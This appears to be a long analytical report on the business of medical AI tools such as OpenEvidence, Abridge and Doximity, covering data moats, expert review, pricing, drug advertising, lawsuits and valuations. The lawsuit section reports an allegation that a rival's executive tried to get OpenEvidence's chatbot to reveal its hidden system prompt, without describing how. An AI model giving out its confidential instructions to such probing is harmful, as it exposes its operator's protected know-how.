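Nuance's Dragon dictation software, which is used in medicine, once needed training on each user's voice, so it became more accurate the longer someone used it. Then researchers built systems that could understand almost anyone after training on existing collections of speech. Many companies could now offer good speech recognition, so the years that users had spent training Dragon protected Nuance much less. The corrections that scribe vendors collect could also protect them less if general-purpose models learn to write good notes without that data.

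### The investors' case against data moats

In *The Empty Promise of Data Moats*, Casado and Lauten (2019) argue that most companies overestimate how well their data protects them. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that had itself promoted the idea of "data network effects". A telephone network becomes more useful as people join because they can call one another, but a software company's customers usually don't interact, so the company gets only the ordinary benefits of having more data.

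They think those benefits shrink as a company collects more data. The first transcripts cover the common requests, and later ones mostly repeat them. Each new piece of useful information costs more to find and helps fewer customers. Data also goes stale, so a larger collection takes more work to maintain.

Their main example is a customer-support chatbot that Arun Chaganty of Eloquent Labs studied. Its coverage of customers' requests levelled off at about 40%, and after that more transcripts brought no advantage, because people phrased so many of the remaining requests in ways nobody had used before.

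The 40% ceiling now looks dated. Decagon reports that its agents resolve about 70% of Chime's chats and calls, although resolving a call isn't quite the same as covering a type of request. Most of that progress probably comes from language models that can handle unfamiliar sentences, not from larger collections of transcripts. That would support Casado and Lauten's broader argument, because Decagon's rivals can buy access to similar models.

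They say data can still protect a company when few sources exist, or when the people who hold it are reluctant to share it with more than one vendor. Recorded medical visits partly fit, since every additional vendor means another security review. But hospitals often test several scribes before choosing one, and each of those vendors may get some recordings.

Another exception is a product whose users care a lot about small gains in accuracy. Casado and Lauten mention cancer screening, where a test that is 85% accurate will get far more use than one that is 80% accurate. Hagiu and Wright make a similar point about the crash-warning systems that Mobileye sells to carmakers. Reaching 90% accuracy takes a moderate amount of driving data, and reaching 99% takes much more. But the last few percentage points are worth the most because they prevent crashes.

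### Rare questions at OpenEvidence

Nadler told Sequoia Capital that in medicine "everything is an edge case". If that is right, a tool with more users should have an advantage, because it receives more of the rare questions.

If 400,000 doctors use a tool, and each uses it to look up a condition they meet once in a 30-year career, the company gets about 13,000 questions on that condition a year. A rival with 40,000 doctors gets about 1,300, which is probably enough to learn what doctors want to know. The difference matters more for a condition that only one doctor in 10,000 ever meets. The larger company gets a question about it roughly once a year, and the rival gets one every seven or eight years.

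But collecting users' questions doesn't give a company the answers. OpenEvidence can learn from its search log that doctors are asking about a rare drug interaction, and it can improve its search for the relevant papers. If no paper exists, more questions won't show which drug is safer. The company would have to learn what happened to the patients, which the log doesn't record.

Some parts of the log also lose value faster than others. Nadler said that, by OpenEvidence's conservative estimate, medical knowledge doubles every five years. An answer that doctors liked in 2024 may be wrong by 2029, but a record of how doctors phrase their questions should stay useful for longer.

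OpenEvidence hasn't emphasised learning from doctors' questions when explaining its quality. Sequoia's summary of the 2025 interview attributes that quality to training "only" on peer-reviewed literature, using several specialised models and showing citations. Taken literally, that excludes doctors' questions from the training data, though the company could still use them to improve its search results.

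In Feng and colleagues' study, OpenEvidence performed strongly on its own users' questions, which is consistent with learning from use. But engineers could have produced the same lead by reading a sample of the questions and adjusting the product by hand.

### Recorded visits at Abridge

Abridge has an unusual combination of data: what the doctor and patient said, what the model drafted and, at least in some cases, what the doctor signed. A collection of finished notes can't replace that combination. Hagiu and Wright describe a similar situation at x.ai, a startup whose software scheduled meetings by email. Its founder argued that Google's huge store of emails and calendars was little help to a competitor, because it contained no examples of people negotiating with an AI agent.

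Epic was in Google's position until recently. Its customers had written notes in its software for decades, but the record didn't include the conversations behind them. Since February 2026, Epic's own scribe has been able to produce the same combination of conversations and notes as Abridge's. If the learning curve is flat, Epic needs only a modest number of visits to get close to Abridge, and it has enough hospitals to collect them quickly. Like Abridge, it needs the hospitals' permission to learn from the visits.

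None of these companies appears to have published a measurement of how much its product improves with use. A convincing test would be to train one version of a product on all the available corrections and another on a tenth of them, then compare the two on the same new visits. If the first version made 10 errors per hundred notes and the second made 12, *b* would be about 0.08. Abridge could run this test with data it already has, if its contracts allow it.

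Abridge says clinicians keep 85% of its draft text, but a rise in that share would not by itself show that the product had learned from use. The notes could have improved, but doctors could also have come to trust the scribe and check less carefully, or Abridge could have switched to a better underlying model. The exam score that Bruce reported for Darwin doesn't measure learning from use either, because a model can score well without ever having had a user.

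### Expert review at Doximity

Doximity asks experts directly for their judgements through its PeerCheck programme, in which medical researchers and specialists review answers from its AI assistant. A reviewed answer carries a certification and a link to the reviewer's profile. More than 10,000 physicians had completed tens of thousands of reviews by February 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Doximity CEO bullish on winning the AI market in 2026* (2026). Eric Topol, a cardiologist and well-known writer on medical AI, edits the programme with Regina Benjamin, a former US surgeon general.

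These reviews should be much better training material than clicks. A reviewer can point out that an answer overstates a weak trial or leaves out a test the patient needs, and explain why. Omissions were the most common harmful error in the NOHARM study, and an expert is more likely to notice one than a doctor who had to ask the question.

In July, Lazarus wrote that every answer from Doximity's assistant runs through PeerCheck. The February figures make it hard to believe that a physician checks each one. More than 300,000 clinicians had used Doximity's AI tools in the previous quarter, so if each had asked a single question, the answers would have outnumbered the reviews. A doctor between patients also can't wait for a reviewer. Doximity may reuse a reviewed answer when someone else asks the same question, but that works least well for unusual questions.

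Expert review is also hard to scale. At ten minutes per review, a million reviews would take each of 10,000 physicians about 17 hours, which is feasible. But OpenEvidence received more than 42 million questions in one month. At that volume, Doximity would have to choose which answers to review, and choosing well could matter more than having more reviewers.

Jeff Tangney, Doximity's chief executive, told investors that the company had "very large moats" in its hospitals and doctors, and also pointed to its PeerCheck reviewers. Doximity can recruit reviewers more easily than a newcomer because most US physicians are already members, but those reviewers could presumably review for OpenEvidence too. Tangney also stressed that readers trust a named expert, which may help sell the product even if the reviews don't improve its answers.

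Doximity's first place in NOHARM can't show whether learning from use improved its product, because the study tested whole products. Doximity is also seeking expert content from outside the company. *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems* (Landi, 2026) reported a partnership with UpToDate in November. A competitor can obtain some of this expert judgement through a similar partnership, as Abridge has.

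### What the lawsuits protected

OpenEvidence has gone to court to protect its know-how from competitors. It sued Pathway Medical in February 2025, and Doximity and Veracity Health that June.

In the Pathway case, OpenEvidence alleged that Louis Mullie, then Pathway's chief medical officer, had tried to get OpenEvidence's chatbot to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide its answers. Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) replied that this was a single 15-minute chat on a public platform, and that OpenEvidence hadn't alleged that Pathway obtained any part of the prompt. Pathway also argued that OpenEvidence had failed to identify a trade secret, and noted that Anthropic publishes some of its own system prompts.

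No court decided who was right. Doximity bought Pathway in August 2025, and OpenEvidence dropped its suit against Pathway in October to pursue the allegations in its case against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). OpenEvidence settled with Veracity the same month.

The Doximity case began as a trade-secrets suit, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025), but by the end of October its focus had moved to access. The amended complaint, as Doximity (2026) described it to investors, contained no trade-secret claim. It alleged violation of a federal computer-access law, breach of contract, unjust enrichment and trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property).

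In January 2026 the judge dismissed the trespass claim and let the other three continue. Doximity's counterclaims, including false advertising and defamation, also survived. The two companies paused the case for mediation in June, and Hughes (2026) reported a settlement on 20 October in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*.

A company can't claim a trade secret in something that competitors can readily find out by proper means. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) points out that the Pathway case settled before a court could apply that rule to what users can learn from an AI product, which leaves the main legal question open. Even a company with a valid trade secret may struggle to prove that a rival's model uses it. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* discusses this difficulty in connection with xAI's suit against OpenAI, which a judge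 dismissed because xAI hadn't tied OpenAI's own conduct to the alleged theft by former xAI employees.

The claims that survived in the Doximity case could have restricted how a rival used OpenEvidence's website, but they couldn't have stopped Doximity from asking its own 10,000 reviewers the same medical questions and reaching the same conclusions.

Corrections and question logs are harder to copy than a system prompt because users never see them. Hagiu and Wright make this point about call centres, where a company can use feedback to assign difficult calls to its best staff without showing competitors how. This secrecy probably protects a medical AI company better than a lawsuit, at least until an employee leaves or a competitor finds another way to get the knowledge. Doximity, for example, bought Pathway and built Pathway's data and AI into its own assistant within months, much faster than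 collecting the same material from users.

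## How vertical AI products are sold and whether the revenue lasts

Doximity could afford to buy Pathway because it already had a profitable business, with drug makers, health systems and medical recruiters paying for its network. Doximity reported that its operations brought in $93.9 million in cash in the quarter of the purchase. OpenEvidence and Abridge had no older business to draw on, so they had to earn revenue from the AI itself, OpenEvidence from advertisers and Abridge from hospitals.

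| | Who uses it | Who pays | Who approves first use | What ends the revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | Verified US clinicians | Drug and device makers | The clinician | Advertisers move their budgets, or clinicians stop asking questions |
| Abridge | Clinicians at customer hospitals | The health system | Hospital committees and executives | The health system doesn't renew |
| Doximity's AI suite | Network members and staff at client hospitals | Health systems, while drug makers fund much of the wider network | The clinician (free version) or the hospital (paid version) | A hospital cancels, or drug makers cut their marketing |
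| UpToDate | Staff at subscribing hospitals and individual subscribers | Mostly hospitals | The hospital or the subscriber | The hospital or the subscriber cancels |

OpenEvidence can lose revenue even if doctors are happy with it. A cardiologist may ask it 50 questions a week, but once a heart drug loses its patent, the drug's maker has much less reason to pay to reach that cardiologist.

### Advertising at OpenEvidence

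Sacra, a research firm that estimates private companies' finances, puts OpenEvidence's annualised revenue at $7.9 million at the end of 2024, $150 million a year later and $300 million in July 2026. The last figure also appears in PYMNTS's *Medical AI Startup OpenEvidence Weighs $200 Million Funding Round* (2026), which relays a report by The Information that cites a person involved in the fundraising talks. Sacra may have drawn on the same report, so the two sources may not be independent.

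Annualised revenue usually means a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. If a company sells year-long subscriptions, this figure is close to what customers have agreed to pay, but if it sells advertising, the figure is accurate only if the next 11 months are as good as the last one.

Sacra reports advertising prices of $1,000 or more per thousand views, so an advertiser may pay a dollar to show one doctor one advertisement. At $25 million a month, OpenEvidence earns about 83 cents for each of the 30 million questions and consultations it reported for May.

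OpenEvidence also keeps a reported 90% of that money after the direct costs of running the service (its gross margin). But PYMNTS reports that the company was only breaking even on cash in July. If the 90% margin still held, it was spending about $270 million a year on everything else, including training its own models. In January, it had announced that it would invest heavily in research and computing. It could probably become profitable quickly by training fewer models, if rented ones worked nearly as well.

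### How a hospital buys a scribe

Suppose a health system with 1,000 clinicians wants an ambient scribe. Its executives draw up a shortlist, often using KLAS rankings, which Sacra's *Abridge* describes as a primary filter for enterprise buyers.

A small group of clinicians then tries one or more products in a pilot. Seattle Children's tested Abridge for 90 days in 18 paediatric specialties. Sacra reports an average 79% reduction in documentation effort across 72% of eligible visits. "Effort" can mean many things, and the Wisconsin trial found a much smaller saving of about 22 minutes a day. A 90-day pilot is a better test of whether clinicians will use a scribe than of how much time it saves.

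The security and privacy review has to start before the pilot, because the pilot records real patients. Security staff check where the audio goes, who can open it and how long the vendor keeps it. Lawyers negotiate the privacy contract, which may also determine whether the vendor can learn from the hospital's notes. Federal buyers add their own requirements. Pennic reports that Abridge works under a formal security authorisation at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and processes patient data in dedicated cloud environments.

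Integration takes more of the hospital's own staff time. Clinicians can copy and paste during a pilot, but a rollout to 1,000 clinicians needs a connection to the EHR, along with the hospital's templates and order lists. Sacra reports that Abridge's price varies with how complex this work is.

Clinical leaders then decide whether the error rate is acceptable and which departments should use the product first. Tangney told investors that hospital AI committees care deeply about accuracy because they could be liable for what the software produces, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Doximity bets big on hospital adoption of enterprise AI*. This claim helps his sales pitch, but it also explains why the committees move slowly.

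The finance department can more easily calculate how much time the scribe must save to cover its price. Sacra estimates that Abridge charges about $2,500 per clinician per year, or $2.5 million for this health system. If an hour of a clinician's time is worth $150, the scribe must save each clinician about 17 hours a year, or a little over four minutes a working day. Microsoft's DAX, which Sacra prices at $600 a month, would have to save 12 or 13 minutes a day. Both calculations assume that the hospital can turn the saved minutes into something of value.

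Training 1,000 clinicians for an hour each adds $150,000 of their time to the cost of the rollout. Uptake is also gradual. At UCHealth in Colorado, a little over a third of about 6,000 clinicians were active Abridge users by February 2026.

Slow uptake matters at renewal, when the hospital can compare what it paid for with what people used. If a hospital buys 6,000 licences at $2,500 each and only 2,000 clinicians use them, it's paying $7,500 per user. Some of Abridge's contracts avoid this problem by charging per visit processed.

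Sacra's *OpenEvidence wins physicians bypassing procurement* estimates that approval and implementation often take 18 to 24 months for tools like Abridge. On that estimate, a hospital that started looking in August 2025, when Epic announced its scribe, would finish between February and August 2027, so many hospitals that started looking after the announcement haven't finished yet.

The long sales process protects Abridge from other startups, which must also go through it, but protects it much less from Epic. It is also expensive, because the vendor has to pay its sales staff for a year or more before the contract brings in much money. Freed, which sells a scribe to individual doctors and small practices for $99 a month, reached $13 million in annual recurring revenue with four salespeople, by Sacra's estimate. But its customers can also cancel easily, because they don't need a committee's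 approval.

### AI added to an existing subscription

Doximity and UpToDate can sell AI through their existing contracts. Landi reports that more than 190 health systems and other organisations had bought Doximity's AI suite by November 2026, up from 165 a quarter earlier. Sales to existing customers also help Doximity, since a hospital that already pays for its telehealth tools can add AI to its contract.

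Those sales have not yet sped up Doximity's growth. In the quarter to September 2025, revenue was $168.5 million, up 23% on the year before. A year later, quarterly revenue was $174.5 million, up only 4% (Edgeman, 2026, *Doximity Q2 Earnings Call Highlights*). The number of AI customers grew by about 15% in a single quarter, though, so either the AI contracts are still small or weakness elsewhere is hiding their effect.

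The costs came sooner. In the quarter to June 2026, Doximity's revenue rose 7% to $156.6 million, but its net income fell from $53 million to $24 million. This was at least partly due to AI spending, as clinicians' use of the tools grew faster than the company had expected. By the following quarter, Edgeman reports, each unit of AI use cost less, and Doximity raised its forecast for the year.

Hospitals pay for Doximity's AI, but the company, like OpenEvidence, also expects drug makers to pay. It launched an AI search product for them in April 2026, which had brought in no revenue by the end of June. Doximity expected most of the revenue already under contract to arrive in the quarter to December. An analyst at the investment bank William Blair called the opportunity a multibillion-dollar "paid search market".

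UpToDate relies much more on hospitals than OpenEvidence does. Sacra estimates that UpToDate's revenue grew 8% in 2025 to about $690 million, with about 80% coming from institutions. OpenEvidence's revenue grew about 19-fold that year, so a free rival can spread very quickly without immediately taking revenue from the paid product. However, some of UpToDate's hospitals may have been in the middle of contracts.

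### Revenue per clinician

Nadler counted 860,000 US clinicians as OpenEvidence users in May, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches hands-free voice AI feature*. The company's $300 million comes to about $349 for each of them, or $427 for each of the 703,265 clinicians who were active in June.

| | Calculation | Revenue per clinician per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence, mid-2026 | $300 million ÷ 860,000 or 703,265 | $349 to $427 |
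| Abridge, price estimates | $2,500 (Sacra) or $250 × 12 (Yang) | $2,500 to $3,000 |
| Doximity, year to March 2026 | $645 million ÷ 650,000 | About $990 |
| UpToDate, 2025 | $690 million ÷ 3 million | About $230 |

A scribe subscription therefore brings in roughly six to nine times as much per clinician as OpenEvidence's advertising. Abridge would need only 120,000 clinicians at $2,500 each to match OpenEvidence's $300 million.

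Sacra's *5–10x ARPU Through EHR Integration* gives a much lower figure for advertising revenue, about $124 per user. This matches Sacra's estimate of $50 million in annualised revenue for June 2025, spread over about 400,000 users. If both estimates are right, OpenEvidence roughly tripled its revenue per clinician in a year while adding users.

The Abridge prices are probably higher than what large customers pay. Kaiser Permanente made Abridge available to 24,600 physicians. At $2,500 each, Kaiser would pay $61.5 million a year, more than 60% of the $100 million that Sacra estimates for the whole company in May 2025. Kaiser presumably got a discount or was paying for only part of the rollout. The estimate is rough, since Sacra's profile elsewhere gives a price range of $300 to $600 a month. Yang gives $250 a month for the core transcription product.

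Doximity's figure divides revenue from all its products, including marketing and recruitment, by the 650,000 prescribers who used its workflow tools in one quarter. That figure suggests that OpenEvidence could earn more per doctor than it does now without charging doctors. UpToDate's $230 is low partly because many of its 3 million users are outside the US, where prices may be lower.

### Whether free use can become paid contracts

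OpenEvidence began the year with individual doctors as its users and then moved quickly into hospitals. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cedars-Sinai gives clinicians enterprise access to OpenEvidence* notes that the company called its March agreement with Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, its first enterprise deal. Sutter Health in California had announced its own plans in February, and Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles followed in May. All three offered the tool across the whole organisation without running a pilot first.

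Their speed supports the idea that reaching doctors first makes hospitals easier to win. Nicholas Gavin, Mount Sinai's chief clinical innovation officer, said doctors were asking for the tool. One senior physician answered "Yesterday" when Gavin asked how soon the hospital should adopt it.

But in May all three were using the ad-supported version rather than paying for a subscription. A committee can approve a popular free tool without weighing it against hiring nurses or buying a scanner, so the three quick decisions don't show how they would respond to a $2 million bill.

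Nadler told Fierce Healthcare that OpenEvidence was developing an ad-free enterprise version for large health systems that wanted one. He compared it to Anthropic's business model and expected to charge for customisation and other additions to the free version. At a STAT event that month, co-founder Ziegler also said it was time to aim beyond individual clinicians. STAT's *OpenEvidence makes its pitch to hospitals* reported doubts about whether advertising could keep the company growing.

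OpenEvidence will find it harder to charge after launching its free hospital integration in December, because the free version already has features hospitals might have paid for. It can combine published evidence with a patient's chart and the hospital's own protocols. According to Pennic, over 60% of questions at Cedars-Sinai drew on the chart six months after launch. The published terms don't specify whether clinicians will see advertisements.

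A hospital could still pay OpenEvidence to remove advertisements. Advertising earns OpenEvidence $349 per clinician per year, or about $1.75 million from a health system with 5,000 clinicians, so it would need to charge the system at least that much to replace that revenue. Sacra's *Free access bypasses hospital procurement* puts an UpToDate licence at around $500 per seat. If the health system replaced UpToDate with an ad-free OpenEvidence at $349, it would save about $755,000 a year. A price between $349 and $500 could therefore benefit both sides, provided clinicians are willing to give up UpToDate.

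Sacra suggests that OpenEvidence could earn five to ten times as much per user from enterprise contracts as from advertising. Based on the older figure of $124 in advertising revenue per user, that would be $620 to $1,240, which is more than the price of an UpToDate seat. Based on the 2026 figure of $349, it would be $1,745 to $3,490, which is about the price of Abridge. OpenEvidence would find it hard to charge that much while giving away its own scribe.

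Doximity is the best evidence that hospitals will pay for a tool their doctors can use free. Its assistant, Ask, grew out of a free product, and health systems now buy it under contract, as Lazarus reported. Tangney expects the fear of leaking patient data to push hospitals toward a single approved supplier, as has already happened at companies that once let programmers choose their own AI coding tools.

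If Tangney is right, hospitals will pay more for control and legal protection than for better answers. OpenEvidence already includes a privacy contract in its free offer, so Doximity's contracts may be harder to sell.

### Drug advertising beside clinical answers

A doctor who asks which drug to prescribe may see an advertisement for one of the candidates. The advertisement could bias the doctor's choice, or the company's dependence on drug makers' advertising could bias the answer.

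Shaun Miller, the chief health informatics officer at Cedars-Sinai, defended the arrangement to Fierce Healthcare by pointing out that medical journals have long carried advertising. This is a fair point, since doctors have trusted the journals anyway. Most people would also rather have a free tool with advertisements than no tool.

Unlike journals, which doctors usually read without a particular patient in mind, OpenEvidence reaches doctors when they are about to make a decision. That is probably why advertisers pay so much. If a drug maker earns $10,000 from each new patient and pays $1 per view, its campaign breaks even when one view in 10,000 leads a doctor to prescribe the drug to one more patient. An effect several times larger would be very profitable but still too small for any individual doctor to notice, so doctors' confidence that advertisements don't sway them is weak reassurance.

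OpenEvidence has other interests that could conflict with neutral answers. Sacra reports that doctors can generate prescriptions inside the product through a partnership with Tandem. A project with Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, includes supporting the adoption of approved medicines. OpenEvidence is also developing its own treatments for rare cancers. If one reaches the market, the company will be answering doctors' questions about a drug it sells.

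Hospital records raise a further worry, because a patient's chart would be very useful for choosing which advertisement to show. According to Sacra, OpenEvidence uses patient data at Cedars-Sinai only for individual care decisions and doesn't store it. Other hospitals would be wise to put the same limits in their contracts.

So far, advertising doesn't seem to have driven many doctors away. Use and revenue both grew quickly in 2026, and Cedars-Sinai and Mount Sinai accepted the advertisements. But doctors could keep using a free tool because it's useful while trusting it a little less, and growth figures wouldn't show that. If a newspaper showed that answers favoured an advertiser's drug, doctors could suddenly change their view, and hospitals might drop the tool faster than they adopted it.

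Researchers could check OpenEvidence's answers for advertising influence without the company's help. They could ask the same treatment questions every week, before and after advertising campaigns for particular drugs begin, and have specialists who don't know the dates judge whether the recommendations shift. Measuring the effect on doctors is harder because OpenEvidence would have to hide advertisements from a random half of its users and compare what the two halves prescribe. Drug makers would probably like to see that result too, but a large effect would embarrass OpenEvidence, and finding none would hurt its advertising sales.

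A vendor that charges hospitals for its AI assistant may also earn money from drug makers. Doximity, for example, sells its assistant to hospitals as a trustworthy product while selling AI search marketing to drug makers. Before signing, a hospital should ask any vendor what share of its revenue comes from the companies whose drugs its assistant discusses.

### Scribe prices at renewal

Abridge has several cheaper rivals. It charges $208 to $250 per clinician per month, compared with $119 for Nabla, $99 for Freed and a rumoured price of about $80 for Epic. OpenEvidence includes a scribe at no charge, which Asplund sees as undercutting paid products such as Freed and Suki. Only Microsoft's DAX costs more than Abridge, at up to $600.

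No scribe company appears to have published what its customers paid at renewal after Epic released its own scribe. Prices will probably fall, because a hospital can use Epic's scribe to negotiate a discount even if it prefers a competitor's.

A vendor can cut its price without losing revenue if enough additional clinicians use the product. If Abridge cut its annual price from $2,500 to Nabla's $1,428, it would need 75% more clinicians to earn the same amount. That is possible at a hospital like UCHealth, where only about a third of clinicians were active users. To match Epic's rumoured $960, Abridge would need 2.6 times as many users as it has now, which would take almost every clinician at UCHealth.

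If all 24,600 Kaiser physicians already have access, by contrast, a 43% discount would cut Abridge's revenue from Kaiser by 43% unless it could sell Kaiser something else. Abridge's total revenue could therefore grow for several years despite a falling price, because the effect would show only once its customers had finished their rollouts. This gives Abridge a strong reason to sell tools for medical coding, insurance approvals and decision support.

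Epic may profit whichever scribe a hospital picks. Sacra describes Abridge's partnership with Epic as involving "significant equity and revenue share arrangements", though it gives no terms. If that is right, Epic receives part of what its customers pay Abridge, which gives it slightly less reason to drive Abridge out of the market. Sharing revenue would also leave Abridge less room to cut prices.

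### The Veterans Affairs contract

Abridge is one of the vendors on a VA contract under which the department can spend up to $775.7 million over five years across all vendors. Individual medical centres and regional networks decide whether to place orders, and with which vendor, so a place on the contract doesn't guarantee Abridge any sales. Abridge won its place through a distribution partner, which presumably keeps a share of any revenue.

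The ceiling works out to about $155 million a year, which would pay for scribes for 62,000 clinicians at $2,500 each. If the VA spent the whole amount and Abridge won a third of it, Abridge would receive about $52 million a year before the distributor's share. If the VA spent half and Abridge won a fifth of that, it would receive about $16 million.

Abridge has a good chance of winning orders. Pennic reports that, after a national pilot, Abridge was working at more than 75 of the VA's 170 medical centres, with thousands of clinicians in primary care and a dozen specialties. It has the security authorisation and works with both of the VA's record systems. A medical centre whose doctors already use Abridge will probably find it easier to order more of it than to start again with another product.

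But pilot sites don't automatically become paying customers, and other vendors can compete for every order. The number and size of the orders will show whether the contract is worth much. Repeat orders from the same medical centres would be even more informative, because they would show that the centres stayed when they could have switched to another vendor on the same contract.

### The $15 billion valuation and a possible sale

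Business Insider reported in September 2026 that OpenEvidence had raised money at a $15 billion valuation and might consider a sale. Stenlund gives the same valuation. Sacra lists the round as $250 million, led by Byers Capital and Andreessen Horowitz.

| Date of round | Raised | Valuation | Estimated annualised revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | $75 million | $1 billion | $7.9 million (end of 2024) | 127 |
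| July 2025 | $210 million | $3.5 billion | $50 million (June 2025) | 70 |
| October 2025 | $200 million | $6.1 billion | No estimate for that month | n/a |
| January 2026 | $250 million | $12 billion | $150 million (end of 2025) | 80 |
| September 2026 | $250 million | $15 billion | $300 million (July 2026) | 50 |

Estimated revenue doubled between the last two rounds, but the valuation rose by only 25%. Investors therefore paid less for each dollar of revenue than in January, though the price was still very high. For comparison, Doximity, which is profitable and growing slowly, was worth about 14 times its annual revenue around the time of the January round, according to Asplund's figures.

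Investors valued OpenEvidence at $15 billion, or about $17,400 for each of the 860,000 clinicians who use it. If the company earns $349 a year from each clinician and keeps 90% after direct costs, it would need about 55 years to earn back the $15 billion from current users. The valuation makes sense only if investors expect much more advertising revenue, successful hospital contracts or a new business such as drug development.

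The September price was also lower than the $20 billion valuation discussed in July. PYMNTS, citing The Information, reported that OpenEvidence had considered raising $200 million at that valuation but was unlikely to go ahead, partly because founders and shareholders would own less of the company. Perhaps the company changed its mind about raising money, or investors wouldn't pay $20 billion.

The same July report gives some support to the talk of a sale, citing an anonymous source who described acquisition talks with a large technology company in the preceding months. But the source was involved in fundraising, when rumours of a buyer can help raise the price. Neither report shows that a sale is likely.

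Abridge's last published valuation is older, from June 2025, when it raised $300 million at $5.3 billion, about 53 times Sacra's revenue estimate for the previous month. Andreessen Horowitz led that round too, so the firm has backed both a business that sells advertising and one that sells to hospitals under contract. Abridge raised another $316 million in April 2026, two months after Epic released its scribe, but without a new published valuation it's hard to tell whether Epic's entry made investors more cautious.

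While OpenEvidence is independent, it has to earn enough from advertisers or hospitals to justify its valuation. A large technology company that bought it might not need that revenue to last, because it could keep the tool free, remove the advertisements and make money by selling hospitals cloud computing or other software. OpenAI has offered clinicians a free version of ChatGPT since April 2026. OpenEvidence's revenue kept growing in the three months after that launch, but an advertiser can follow doctors to another product much faster than a hospital can replace a scribe.
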